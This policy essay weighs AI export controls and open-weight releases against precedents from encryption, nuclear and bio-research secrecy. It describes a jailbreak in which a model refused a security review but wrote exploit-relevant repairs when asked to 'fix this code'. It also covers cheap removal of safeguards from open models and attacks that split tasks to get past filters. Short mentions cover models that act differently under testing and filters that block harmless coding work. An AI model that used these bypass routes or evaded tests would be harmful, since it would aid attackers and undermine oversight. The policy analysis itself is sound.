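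Two months later, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) disclosed Logjam, a similar attack on Diffie-Hellman key exchange, another way for strangers to agree on a key. FREAK depended on a browser bug, but Logjam exploited the protocol's design and so affected every modern browser. Many servers shared the same 512-bit number. After about a week of computing on that number, an attacker could break each connection that used it in about a minute. Logjam exposed 8.4 percent of the million most popular web domains and 14.8 percent of mail servers that offered encryption. According to *The New South Wales iVote System* (2015), it also exposed a server behind a live online election in Australia. One researcher studying the election knew about the flaw at the time but could not disclose it because the browser makers had not yet fixed it.

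Both attacks depended on the weak ciphers that the export rules had put into the protocol. But companies also contributed by leaving those ciphers switched on for fifteen years after they could have removed them, and programmers wrote the browser bug that made FREAK possible.

There is strong evidence that the controls left systems exposed, but the evidence that attackers exploited the weakness is thin. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, writes in the company's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that attackers loved the weak ciphers and that the controls "sparked a wildfire of global exploitation". But the team that found Logjam thought attackers had probably not used it widely, and Green describes a demonstration and no actual thefts.

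### What open weights offer defenders

The signatories of the July 2026 open letter argued that open models are safer partly because outsiders can examine them. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (*Open-Access AI*, 2024) partly agree. Anyone can test an open model for weaknesses and publish the results, while the public has to trust a closed model's developer. But outsiders can learn much less from weights than from source code. A programmer who finds a bug in Linux can usually trace its cause and submit a fix. Someone who notices that a model overuses the word "delve" can only guess that the habit came from formal Nigerian English in its training data, because developers of open-weight models often keep that data secret.

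The case that open weights improve security is stronger for safety research. RAND's researchers could remove the safeguards from leading open models, and report how cheap it was, because they had the weights. That finding is useful, and the developers might not have published it. However, it warned of the problem without providing a fix, and anyone with bad intentions can also remove the safeguards, at a cost that Nobel and colleagues put at less than $200.

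Defenders can also run open models on their own systems. Stout thinks local models may be the only economical way to detect phishing emails, review logs and investigate suspicious activity across billions of devices, because a $200-a-month subscription to a leading closed model is far too expensive for each one. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a competition for AI systems that find and repair software flaws and released the results as open source. Many security professionals use open models every day to audit software, according to *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, which Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised in June 2026. Hugging Face used a Chinese open model to investigate the break-in that July, which shows that the need can be urgent. These are good reasons to expect open models to help defenders, but neither Stout nor the letter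 gives an estimate of how many attacks defenders have stopped with open models that they could not have stopped with closed ones.

Most defensive security work does not need a frontier model. A rule against publishing the weights of the most dangerous models would still leave defenders with tools for reading logs and catching phishing. It would hurt them most in searching for unknown software flaws, because better models find more of them.

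### The dispute over "fix this code"

The hardest case is a model that does the same task for attackers and defenders. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 in response to a report by Amazon researchers. Both models were closed, so the dispute was not about open weights, but it tested whether a control could stop attackers without depriving defenders of the same tools.

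Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Moussouris, who described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers collected open-source code with known flaws, added new code with planted flaws, and asked Fable to review it for security issues. Fable refused, but when they asked it to "fix this code", it wrote repairs. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the repairs into scripts for testing them.

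Moussouris argued that finding, fixing and testing is what defenders do every day, and that removing the ability would make the model worse at repairing software. She suggested a T-shirt labelled as a munition, after the shirts that the cryptographer Adam Back had printed with encryption code in 1995. But *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) points out that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to learn where the flaws are. *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (Schneier, 2026) makes the wider point that Fable needs much less expertise from its user than earlier models did, which helps people who want to do harm as much as anyone else.

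About 100 security professionals had signed Stamos's letter by mid-June. They claimed that restricting Fable protected nobody, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's other models and China's Kimi 2.7 could reproduce the results in Amazon's report. They also claimed that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. These claims are hard to reconcile, because alternatives good enough for attackers were presumably good enough for defenders doing the same work. Both can be true if Fable was better at other defensive tasks, but it may then have been better at other kinds of attack too. Kahn notes that Amazon's method did not unlock Mythos's most worrying ability, which was linking several flaws into a complete attack without help.

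The stronger complaint is that policy binds defenders but not attackers, as the chief executive of the security firm Nozomi Networks told SC Media. Even AI Village, a group of security researchers that accepts governments' right to regulate AI, thought this order did much more harm than good. Moussouris had seen a similar mistake in 2013, when the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added export controls on "intrusion software" so broad that they covered sharing information about flaws and attacks. She spent years on the American team that eventually won exemptions for defensive work.

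Defenders were still worse off after the government lifted the order, because Anthropic tightened Fable's filters. Requests that trigger them now go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the company concedes that the filters flag more harmless coding requests than before. Moussouris compares this with the weak ciphers of the 1990s, and in both cases ordinary users got a worse product because of fears about other people. But export-grade ciphers exposed users to attack, whereas a refusal only denies a defender some help. Anthropic can also loosen the filters for everyone at once, without waiting for millions of server operators to change their settings.

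### The offence-defence balance

The offence-defence balance describes whether wider access to a technology helps attackers or defenders more. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out what determines this balance when researchers publish knowledge that could be misused. The paper leaves aside the other benefits of publication, such as economic growth and scientific progress, so it covers only some of what matters in deciding what to publish.

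How much publication helps attackers depends on two things:

- whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, for example by discovering it themselves;
- whether they are able to understand and apply it.

The people an AI model helps most are those skilled enough to use its knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Published weights widen this group by helping people who could run a model but could never afford to train one.

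The same two conditions matter for defenders, as do three others: how many more people will look for a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to put in place everywhere it is needed. Software does well on all three. Programmers can often write a repair within weeks, the repair removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it.

FREAK is a good test of the last condition. The share of trusted sites that accepted export-grade keys fell from 36.7 to 6.5 percent after the disclosure, according to Censys' *The FREAK Attack* (2015). Most of the exposed sites belonged to a few companies, such as Akamai, that deliver web pages for others, so a handful of engineers could protect millions of sites. Among the million most popular domains, where each owner had to install the free repair separately, the share had fallen only from 9.6 to 8.5 percent.

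In other fields, publishing a weakness helps defenders less. In 2003 Matt Blaze, the cryptographer who had found the flaw in the Clipper chip, showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, and owners would have had to change the locks by hand. Defence is harder still in Shevlane and Dafoe's biological example. Some viruses are very difficult to vaccinate against, and there is no vaccine for HIV, so research on making a new virus may help an attacker without giving anyone else a defence.

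Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They were thinking mostly of misuse that exploits human habits, such as when criminals imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone. People rely on voices to recognise each other, and a software update can't change that. Better detection does not always help either. Grover's developers, who built the model to write fake news so that researchers could study it, found that the articles that got past their detector were harder to catch.

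The conclusion predates models that can find software flaws. These models strengthen the case for openness in one respect, because defenders can use them to find flaws and write repairs. They do not strengthen it in biology because, as Amodei argued, organising a defence could take years.

Shevlane and Dafoe say researchers should not justify publishing something on the ground that someone else will soon publish it, and should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This conflicts with a common argument against controls, that others will release the same thing anyway. The advice is sensible for a profession that can agree on a norm, but the US government cannot decide for laboratories in China, so it has to take into account what they will publish.

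### Giving defenders a head start

Staged access is a middle option between publishing a model and locking it away. Trusted defenders get a capable model first, and everyone else gets it later or gets a weaker version. Security researchers have long handled software flaws in a similar way, telling the maker before the public. OpenAI adopted the idea in 2019, when it held back the larger versions of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear that people would mass-produce fake reviews and news. Two master's students at Brown University soon published a copy to show that the delay was futile. One of them pointed out that the delay for a software flaw is often only about a month. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework suggests the reply that a month is enough for a software flaw because someone is writing a repair, but nobody was going to write one for fake news.

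Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos to a small group of organisations in April 2026, fits the method better because the group could look for flaws and repair them. The public later got Fable, a restricted form of Mythos that Defense One (2026) describes as consumer-safe.

How much a head start helps depends on how long a defence takes. Let d be the days defenders need to find and fix a problem, a the days attackers need to mount an attack once they have the model, and s the length of the head start in days. People are then exposed for d − a − s days, or not at all if that number is negative. The table uses invented values for d and a, and sets s to 120 days, which is about how far open models trail the best closed ones.

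| Target | d | a | Days exposed without a head start | Days exposed with one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website software | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Hospital equipment that is hard to update | 200 | 10 | 190 | 70 |
| A population facing a new virus | 700 | 100 | 600 | 480 |

The head start closes the gap for a website but shortens it by only a fifth for a virus, and even that assumes defenders know which virus to prepare for. Staged access therefore helps mainly against computer attacks, and only if defenders can install repairs as fast as the models find flaws. In July 2026 the White House launched a clearinghouse to check reports of flaws and decide which to fix first, which Moussouris discussed in a post titled "All that Glitters is Not Patched".

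Her main objection to staged access is that most defenders "will never qualify for Mythos access". A company that chooses who counts as a defender will tend to choose large organisations it can vet, though a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains widely used code may need more help. It may also have a commercial reason to favour its customers over its rivals. Letting the government choose is not obviously better. Kahn cites an unnamed source, quoted by Axios, who said the Trump administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", although she serves on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Publishing the criteria and allowing appeals to someone outside the company would answer part of the objection, but vetting would still use up some of the defenders' head start.

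### Where the parallel with encryption holds

Open model weights and encryption are most alike in how they protect privacy. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers does not have to send patients' records to anyone, just as the company that carries an encrypted message cannot read it. By contrast, Nobel and colleagues note that customers who wanted to adapt ChatGPT to their own purposes had to put their data on OpenAI's servers. Fewer people can get this protection from open models than from encryption, because a phone can encrypt messages without noticeably slowing down, while the largest open models need equipment that few people own. Someone who rents the equipment has to trust its owner.

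Like encryption, open weights also give users resilience, because no single company or official can switch the tool off. The June order cut off every user of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but a security team using a downloaded model would have kept working. The drawback is that nobody can withdraw a dangerous open model either.

The parallel is much weaker when the danger is misuse of the technology itself. Encryption protects people whatever ciphers eavesdroppers have, and other people's use of it does not make a shop that never encrypts anything easier to rob. But if everyone has a model that finds software flaws, a shop that is slow to install security updates becomes easier to rob, even if it has never used AI. Owners who promptly use the model to protect their own systems may end up more secure, so whether defenders or attackers benefit more in computing depends largely on how fast people fix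 their software. Access to a model cannot protect anyone from a new biological virus until there is a treatment or vaccine.

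## Whether controls can reach only the dangerous capabilities

Many people would lose something useful if a government restricted capable AI models. The defenders respond, in their fourth premise, that a control can be narrow enough to leave most harmless uses alone, which the encryption controls never did.

### Why key length was a poor dividing line

For most of the 1990s, American officials decided which encryption products companies could export by the length of the key, with a limit of 40 bits and later 56. Key length is easy to check, and it measures how hard a code-breaker must work. But the limit affected criminal and legitimate users alike, because a trafficker hiding a shipment and a bank hiding an account number both need a message that no eavesdropper can read. A thief with cheap equipment could also break a cipher weak enough to satisfy the NSA.

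Officials tried to fix the limit by adding exceptions for particular buyers. They had long favoured banks, and in 1998 they made it easier to export strong encryption to insurers, health organisations and online merchants. With each exception, they conceded that the limit was restricting the wrong people. By 1999 the rules drew so many distinctions that they led to mistakes, as John Hamre of the Defense Department complained.

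Defenders of AI controls have a better starting point than defenders of encryption controls, because a cipher does the same job for everybody, while a model does thousands of jobs, some of which may be separable. A model that knew nothing about growing viruses could still translate a contract. How well the separation works depends on how the rule defines what is restricted.

### Computing power

The closest AI equivalent to key length is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. American proposals usually set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. A chip running continuously at 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about 3,200 years to reach that total, and 10,000 such chips would take about four months. The threshold therefore exempts nearly every university and small company, and developers can tell in advance whether a model will cross it.

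The Biden administration used this line in January 2025. Its rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but exempted models whose weights were public. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that this left most open-source AI development outside the controls. A company that needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign laboratory could post them publicly without one. The rule made some sense as a way to keep valuable secrets from rival countries, but it did nothing to stop criminals from using open models. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of it. The export order of June 2026 set no threshold and instead named two Anthropic models, as Khawam (2026) describes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

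The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. If better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year, developers could match a 2026 model that took 10²⁶ operations with an eighth as many in 2029. Officials would have to lower the threshold to keep covering that ability. The bill requires the Commerce Department to review the threshold at least every two years and to consider gains in efficiency, but it only lets the department raise it. Raising it would keep ordinary models from being covered as computing gets cheaper, but it would also leave more of the dangerous models uncovered.

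Small models can also fall outside the bill's definition. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a much larger one, and the definition counts the computing used to train the small model but does not mention the computing used to produce those answers. The bill also covers only general-purpose models trained on broad data, so a tool trained solely on the genetic sequences of viruses would be exempt at any size. This exemption may be tolerable for now, because a National Academies report cited by Özcan and colleagues found that specialised biological design tools cannot yet produce pandemic-level pathogens on their own.

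The opposite error is to cover a large model that is harmless. This matters less if models above the threshold trigger duties for their developers instead of a ban. Under the FRONTIER Act, every developer above the threshold would have to publish a report on a new model's abilities and risks. Companies with at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years and more than $50 million in revenue would also need a published safety plan and a yearly audit. The biggest companies would have to hire a licensed outside verifier.

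Financial tests also leave gaps. A developer that gives its weights away might earn almost nothing from them and fall below the $500 million revenue test in the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill also covers only systems offered to outsiders and excludes incidents during structured testing. The break-in at Hugging Face that prompted the bill began in an internal test of a model OpenAI had not released.

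### Tests of what a model can do

A more precise control would be based on the dangerous ability itself. Evaluators switch off a model's refusals, give it tasks that stand in for steps of an attack, and compare its results with a limit set in advance. Which models the control covers then depends largely on how the limit is worded.

The FRONTIER Act defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model could contribute by helping with a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapon, carrying out an attack with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The bill excludes information that people can get in a "substantially similar form" from a source other than a general-purpose AI model.

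That exclusion writes the marginal-risk comparison into law. It also prevents a company from excusing its model by comparing it with a rival's, a shifting baseline that can make each new model look harmless. But it may exempt some help that matters. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices did far better with AI than with an internet search alone. Officials would have to decide whether an explanation tailored to one person's mistakes is substantially similar to a textbook.

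A loosely worded capability threshold can be as broad as a compute threshold. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, defines superintelligence partly by the ability to speed up AI research, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The definition has other criteria, such as the ability to keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. If the research criterion were enough by itself, the bill would cover models that AI companies already use every day.

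The tests are immature. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the main requirements in one proposed set of federal rules relied on evaluation methods and certified assessors that "do not yet exist". Evaluators may also miss an ability because they prompted the model poorly, because users later find a better technique, or because the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

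The harm from such errors depends on whether the model is open. Suppose 100 models a year reach testing and five are dangerous. A test that catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of the harmless ones would stop four dangerous models and about ten harmless ones, and one dangerous model would pass. If that model is closed, the developer can fix the mistake after release. If it is open, anyone who wants the dangerous capability can download it, so stopping the other four may achieve little. Evaluators can set a stricter limit to miss fewer dangerous models, but they will then stop more harmless ones.

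These weaknesses are reasons to test more carefully and to retest after release, but they don't favour a compute ban, which would also lead to mistakes and wouldn't take into account what a model does. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but says there is no reason to exempt them from duties to reduce risk.

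### Proposals to block a release

Several proposals in Congress would let the government act on the results of such tests. None had become law by early December 2026.

The broadest proposal came from the Senate, where the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. According to a Reuters report summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the draft would give developers a duty to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. The negotiators disagreed over who should run the tests and had not published any text. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill by 29 September.

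The FRONTIER Act's blocking power is narrower and temporary. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), the secretary of commerce could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a fresh finding, and the secretary would have to justify it at a hearing if the developer asked for one. The bill lists releasing weights among the changes that can require a new risk assessment. An order could stop a planned release of weights, but it could not recall copies after publication.

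Other proposals differ mainly in who decides. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would give the NSA 30 days, and possibly 30 more, to examine a model before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but could go ahead with the release if the government missed its deadline. That protects companies from endless delay, but an understaffed agency could miss the deadline and let a dangerous model through.

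Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge to halt the model. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A judge might guard against political misuse of this power, but Anthropic would be subject to the law and has an obvious interest in making the power hard to use.

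California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk reports, outside audits and incident reporting. Such requirements govern how a company studies and discloses danger, so they restrict little harmless use, but they also stop few releases. Trahan's revised outline of 19 November would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. A week later the revision had no bill text, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not signed on to it.

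Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January. Cruz told reporters he hoped the two parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. But AP reported on 4 December in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that there was still no clear consensus on what a final bill would contain. President Trump has also resisted anything that could hinder the industry.

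### Leaving the dangerous knowledge out

Refusals are a weak safeguard for an open model because the model still has the dangerous knowledge, and a little further training can remove the refusals. A developer could instead keep the model from learning the dangerous material.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on text with material related to biological threats filtered out. Filtering greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject, and the researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on the kind of text they had removed. The models substantially resisted relearning it through as many as 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens (fragments of text), equivalent to roughly 2,000 long books. Earlier safeguards,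 added after the main training, had usually failed within a few dozen steps.

This is the best evidence that a developer can narrow a model and then publish it, but the protection has limits. By a common rule of thumb, training such a model on 300 million tokens takes about 10¹⁹ operations, which a single modern chip could perform within a day. The attacker's main difficulty would be collecting the text, and a well-funded group might collect more than the researchers used. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool, so filtering mainly hinders people who cannot find the right documents themselves. The models were also small, and a much larger one might infer some of what was filtered out of its training data.

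Filtering is harder to apply to hacking than to biology. Finding a flaw in a program takes the same skill whether the aim is to repair it or exploit it, so removing that skill would make a model a worse programming assistant. Biology is partly dual-use too. Between June and August 2025, four leading AI companies disclosed that their models often outperformed human experts in biology, and Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) note in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that the same knowledge could help laboratories develop treatments. But most users of a general model never ask how to grow a virus, while many ask it to fix code.

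Developers can also try to remove an ability after training, or to build in resistance to tampering. Özcan and colleagues describe several such methods as promising but at an early stage, and doubt that researchers have shown that any of them can withstand determined retraining.

### Restricting the user, the request or the materials

A rule can also leave the model alone and limit who gets it. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers based on demonstrated safety:

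- Most models would stay open to everyone.
- Above a defined danger threshold, only credentialed researchers could download the weights, much as approved scientists get medical data from the UK Biobank.
- Others could experiment with a model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that does not hand over the weights.
- Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

The scheme preserves much of the research value of open weights, but a single leak from the middle tier could make the weights available to anyone. Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted them on an internet forum. A sandbox is safer because the weights never leave it, but its users depend on the developer's permission, as they would with a closed model.

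Refusal systems on closed models can target dangerous uses more precisely than other controls, because the developer can judge each request and adjust the filter at any time. But dangerous requests are so rare that most of the requests blocked by even an accurate filter are harmless. Suppose one request in 100,000 is dangerous and the filter wrongly blocks one harmless request in 100. It will block about 1,000 harmless requests for every dangerous one it catches. That may be acceptable if a blocked user can rephrase the question or use an older model. The filter also misses some attackers, who can split a task into harmless-looking pieces or describe an attack as a repair.

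Finally, a government can control the physical steps of an attack, for example by requiring companies that sell custom DNA to screen their orders and customers. This doesn't restrict any AI model, and it works whichever model the attacker used, including a foreign one. But it covers only attacks that need physical materials, so it doesn't help against cyberattacks.

### A narrow rule and a broad one

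Where a control draws the line has large consequences for harmless users. A hypothetical American biology rule would bar developers from publishing a model that, without its safeguards, gives more than a defined amount of help with making a biological weapon. Developers could filter the training data, retest the model and publish it if it passes, while vetted scientists could use the unfiltered version. A hypothetical American compute ban would bar everyone from publishing the weights of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

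| | Biology rule | Compute ban |
|---|---|---|
| Who is restricted | Developers whose models fail the test, and scientists who must apply for the full version | Every developer above the line, and everyone who would have used its open models |
| Harm addressed | Help with biological weapons | Biological, computer and other misuse of large open models |
| Harm missed | Hacking, and models that pass by mistake | Misuse of smaller or specialised models, and of those already published |
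| Lawful use lost | Some work on viruses and vaccines | Private use on a hospital's own computers, outside safety research, and adaptation by schools, companies and governments |

Neither rule would bind a Chinese laboratory that publishes its weights abroad. As of November, the US government had not restricted Chinese open models, and officials were discussing a rule that would only require American companies to disclose that they use them, according to Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The compute ban would therefore push more users towards those models. An article in Just Security, a website on law and national security, makes this argument about governments, universities and start-ups that cannot afford to build a leading model. Another article there argues for judging open models one by one, because export controls would force developers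 to check each user's identity, which would end open access.

The biology rule would have side effects too. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that existing export regulations, written to prevent the spread of biological weapons, may be increasing the risk from these weapons. A badly written test could likewise obstruct scientists who prepare defences against them.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how to weigh a broad rule's added protection against the benefits it gives up. Suppose developers publish ten models above the line each year, and each brings 10 units of lawful benefit. Misuse of the ten would cause 40 units of biological harm and 20 units of harm from hacking, but the availability of foreign models halves the harm either rule can prevent. The compute ban prevents 30 units of harm and gives up 100 units of benefit, a net loss of 70. The biology rule could prevent at most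 20 units, and its test catches four-fifths of the biological danger, so it prevents 16. If two models fail the test and filtering reduces each one's benefit by a tenth, the rule gives up 2 units, for a net gain of 14.

If the harm were ten times as large and everything else stayed the same, the compute ban would gain 200 and the biology rule 158, because the ban also stops hacking and makes no testing errors. The ban does better than the biology rule once the harm is more than seven times the original figure. A large enough danger can therefore justify a broad control even when a narrower one is available, provided the broad one still stops a good share of the harm. If foreign models cut the share that either rule prevents from a half to a twentieth, the ban loses 70 even at ten times the harm, while the biology rule still gains 14.

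## Nuclear and biological information controls as precedents

Controls on nuclear and biological information may be better precedents for AI controls than encryption controls are. The US government has kept knowledge about nuclear weapons secret since the 1940s, and officials in several countries have tried to keep some results in biology out of print. In both fields officials feared mass death, as defenders of AI controls do. If those controls worked, the failure of encryption controls is weaker evidence against controlling AI.

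*The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (House Committee on Government Operations, 1980) compared cryptography with atomic secrets a decade before the crypto wars. It covered both because officials in each field wanted to control ideas that private citizens had worked out for themselves. The government had much more power over nuclear research. The NSA could request a secrecy order on a patent application, and it encouraged cryptographers to submit papers before publication, but research on nuclear weapons was secret automatically, even if someone did it at home.

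### Information that is secret from birth

Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them. The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, reverses the order for what it calls Restricted Data. The term covers all data on:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons;
- the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium;
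- the use of that material to produce energy.

Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it, and stays secret until the government releases it. Lawyers call it "born secret" or "born classified". A companion provision, *42 U.S.C. § 2162*, requires officials to keep reviewing the data and to release whatever they can publish "without undue risk". In 1980, a person who disclosed Restricted Data with reason to believe it would injure the United States or help a foreign nation risked ten years in prison. The government can also ask a judge to stop a disclosure in advance.

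D'Agostino (2021), introducing an interview with the historian Alex Wellerstein, explains the idea behind the rule, which was that the bomb posed such a singular threat to humanity that keeping it secret seemed to need its own legal category. Senator Brien McMahon's first draft, in December 1945, stressed the free exchange of science. But after news broke in early 1946 of Soviet spying on atomic projects in the United States and Canada, his committee made the bill much stricter. Fear of mass harm therefore produced a lasting law in this case, though it did not for encryption after September 11. But in the nuclear case, nobody doubted that the information would help a country build the weapon.

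Officials still had trouble applying the rule to private research. In 1969 KMS Industries, a Michigan company, consulted the Atomic Energy Commission about its work on laser fusion, which might also have helped someone design hydrogen bombs. The commission negotiated unpaid contracts with such companies that gave it a legal basis for controlling what they disclosed. The government can still apply the rule to privately generated information and, according to the Federation of American Scientists, last did so in 2001.

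### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article for The Progressive, a political magazine in Wisconsin, on how a hydrogen bomb works. He had relied on public sources and interviews. The magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. The department replied that parts of it were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. The editors refused, and the government sued.

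On 26 March 1979, Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin barred the magazine from publishing the technical parts. As far as he knew, no American court had restrained a publication in this way before. His reasoning in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) anticipates much of the argument about AI.

The magazine said any diligent reader could find the information. Warren replied that it takes skill to pick out the relevant facts and put them together, and that he had found concepts in the article that were not public. The physicist Hans Bethe had sworn that he did not believe anyone outside the government's weapons programmes knew the design. The magazine also said that other countries would get the bomb eventually. Warren answered that time can matter a great deal, since Hitler's V-1 and V-2 weapons had come too late to change the war. He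 did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide ("One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement"), but he thought it might save a medium-sized country from pursuing dead ends.

Warren decided the case on the "disparity of risk" between two possible mistakes. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but people can repeal bad laws and overturn bad judgments, whereas wrongly allowing it might help bring about a thermonuclear war. His reasoning resembles the maximin rule. He considered how bad each mistake would be and whether the article would speed up the spread of the bomb, but paid much less attention to whether his order could keep the information secret.

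The government could not keep the information secret for long. On 27 August Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, sent three members of Congress and several newspapers a letter containing substantially the same information. The government obtained an order against a student-oriented newspaper in Berkeley that was about to print the letter. The next day the Madison Press Connection, which was not among the known recipients, printed it. On 17 September the government dropped its case, so no higher court ruled on whether Warren had been right. The Progressive ran the article in November, unaltered and six months late according to Morland.

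Bethe may well have been right about what was public in March, but by August an amateur, Hansen, had filled the gap. The lawsuit may have made Hansen's work easier, because by suing, the government confirmed that Morland had got something important right. An earlier attempt at secrecy had also given information away. In April 1940 American physicists agreed to stop publishing work that could help Germany build a bomb. Two years later a young Soviet physicist, G. N. Flyorov, noticed that leading physicists were no longer publishing in the journals, concluded that the Americans had made their research secret, and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb project.

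### What a design is worth without plutonium

In 1964 the Livermore Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, asked recent physics PhDs to design a bomb using only public sources, to test how much protection secrecy provided. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which obtains and publishes government records, three people finished a design in about three years. A laboratory official later told them that their bomb would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb's. They were in the top quarter of American physics doctorates, so not every group of three could have done it.

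Designing the weapon cost much less than producing its plutonium would have. The experiment's estimate was that production would require a reactor and processing plants costing about $60 million, several hundred staff, and about $10 million a year in running costs. Wellerstein makes the same point in Restricted Data's *Weekly Document 8* (2012), noting that a paper design is trivial compared with producing the material, casting the explosives and assembling the device without dying in the process.

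An example with invented numbers shows when a secret design matters. Suppose a country needs three years to design a bomb, six years to make the plutonium and one more year to assemble the weapon. It can do the first two tasks at the same time, so it finishes in seven years. A blueprint that cuts the design work to six months doesn't change this, because the country still has to wait for the plutonium. But a group that steals the plutonium needs four years without the blueprint and eighteen months with it. Keeping the design secret protects people mainly when control of the material has already failed.

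The governments that negotiated the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty seem to have reasoned similarly. As the House committee noted, the treaty in effect conceded that atomic know-how was already public, and instead tried to control the materials through monitoring and inspection. In 1963 President Kennedy had warned of a world with 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and today there are nine. Nobody can say how much of the difference came from scarce material and how much from secrecy, alliances or fear of retaliation.

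American officials still rely on secrecy. When they released records of the Livermore experiment, they removed even the list of unclassified publications that the physicists had used. The National Security Archive, which usually argues for disclosure, found it hard to fault the judgement that weapon designs deserve special protection.

### The bird flu papers

During the Progressive case, the Federation of American Scientists told Judge Warren that research on recombinant DNA might one day lead to means of destruction whose details nobody should publish. The closest case came in 2011, when two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for human flu. H5N1 had killed about 60 percent of the people with recorded infections, but they had caught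 it from birds.

Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out details that would help someone make the virus. The recommendation was not binding, and Fouchier had already announced his main result at a conference in Malta that September.

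The board reversed itself in March 2012, after the scientists had revised their papers and presented new data. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a vote of 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some changes. The majority gave three main reasons:

- The revised papers did not seem to give anyone a virus that was both highly deadly and able to spread through the air.
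- Knowing the mutations might help health officials recognise a dangerous strain in the wild.
- Other countries might stop sharing information if the United States held it back.

The six dissenters thought the paper would enable misuse immediately. They also doubted that health services could use the mutation data soon, because existing surveillance was too slow to catch such a virus before it spread. Eighteen experts who had seen confidential evidence disagreed about the marginal risk of one paper, which suggests how hard it will be to agree about an AI model with thousands of uses. The majority still accepted secrecy in principle, and said that information enabling a virus with both properties should stay out of the paper. The board also wanted a way to give sensitive results to people who needed them for public health, but no such system existed.

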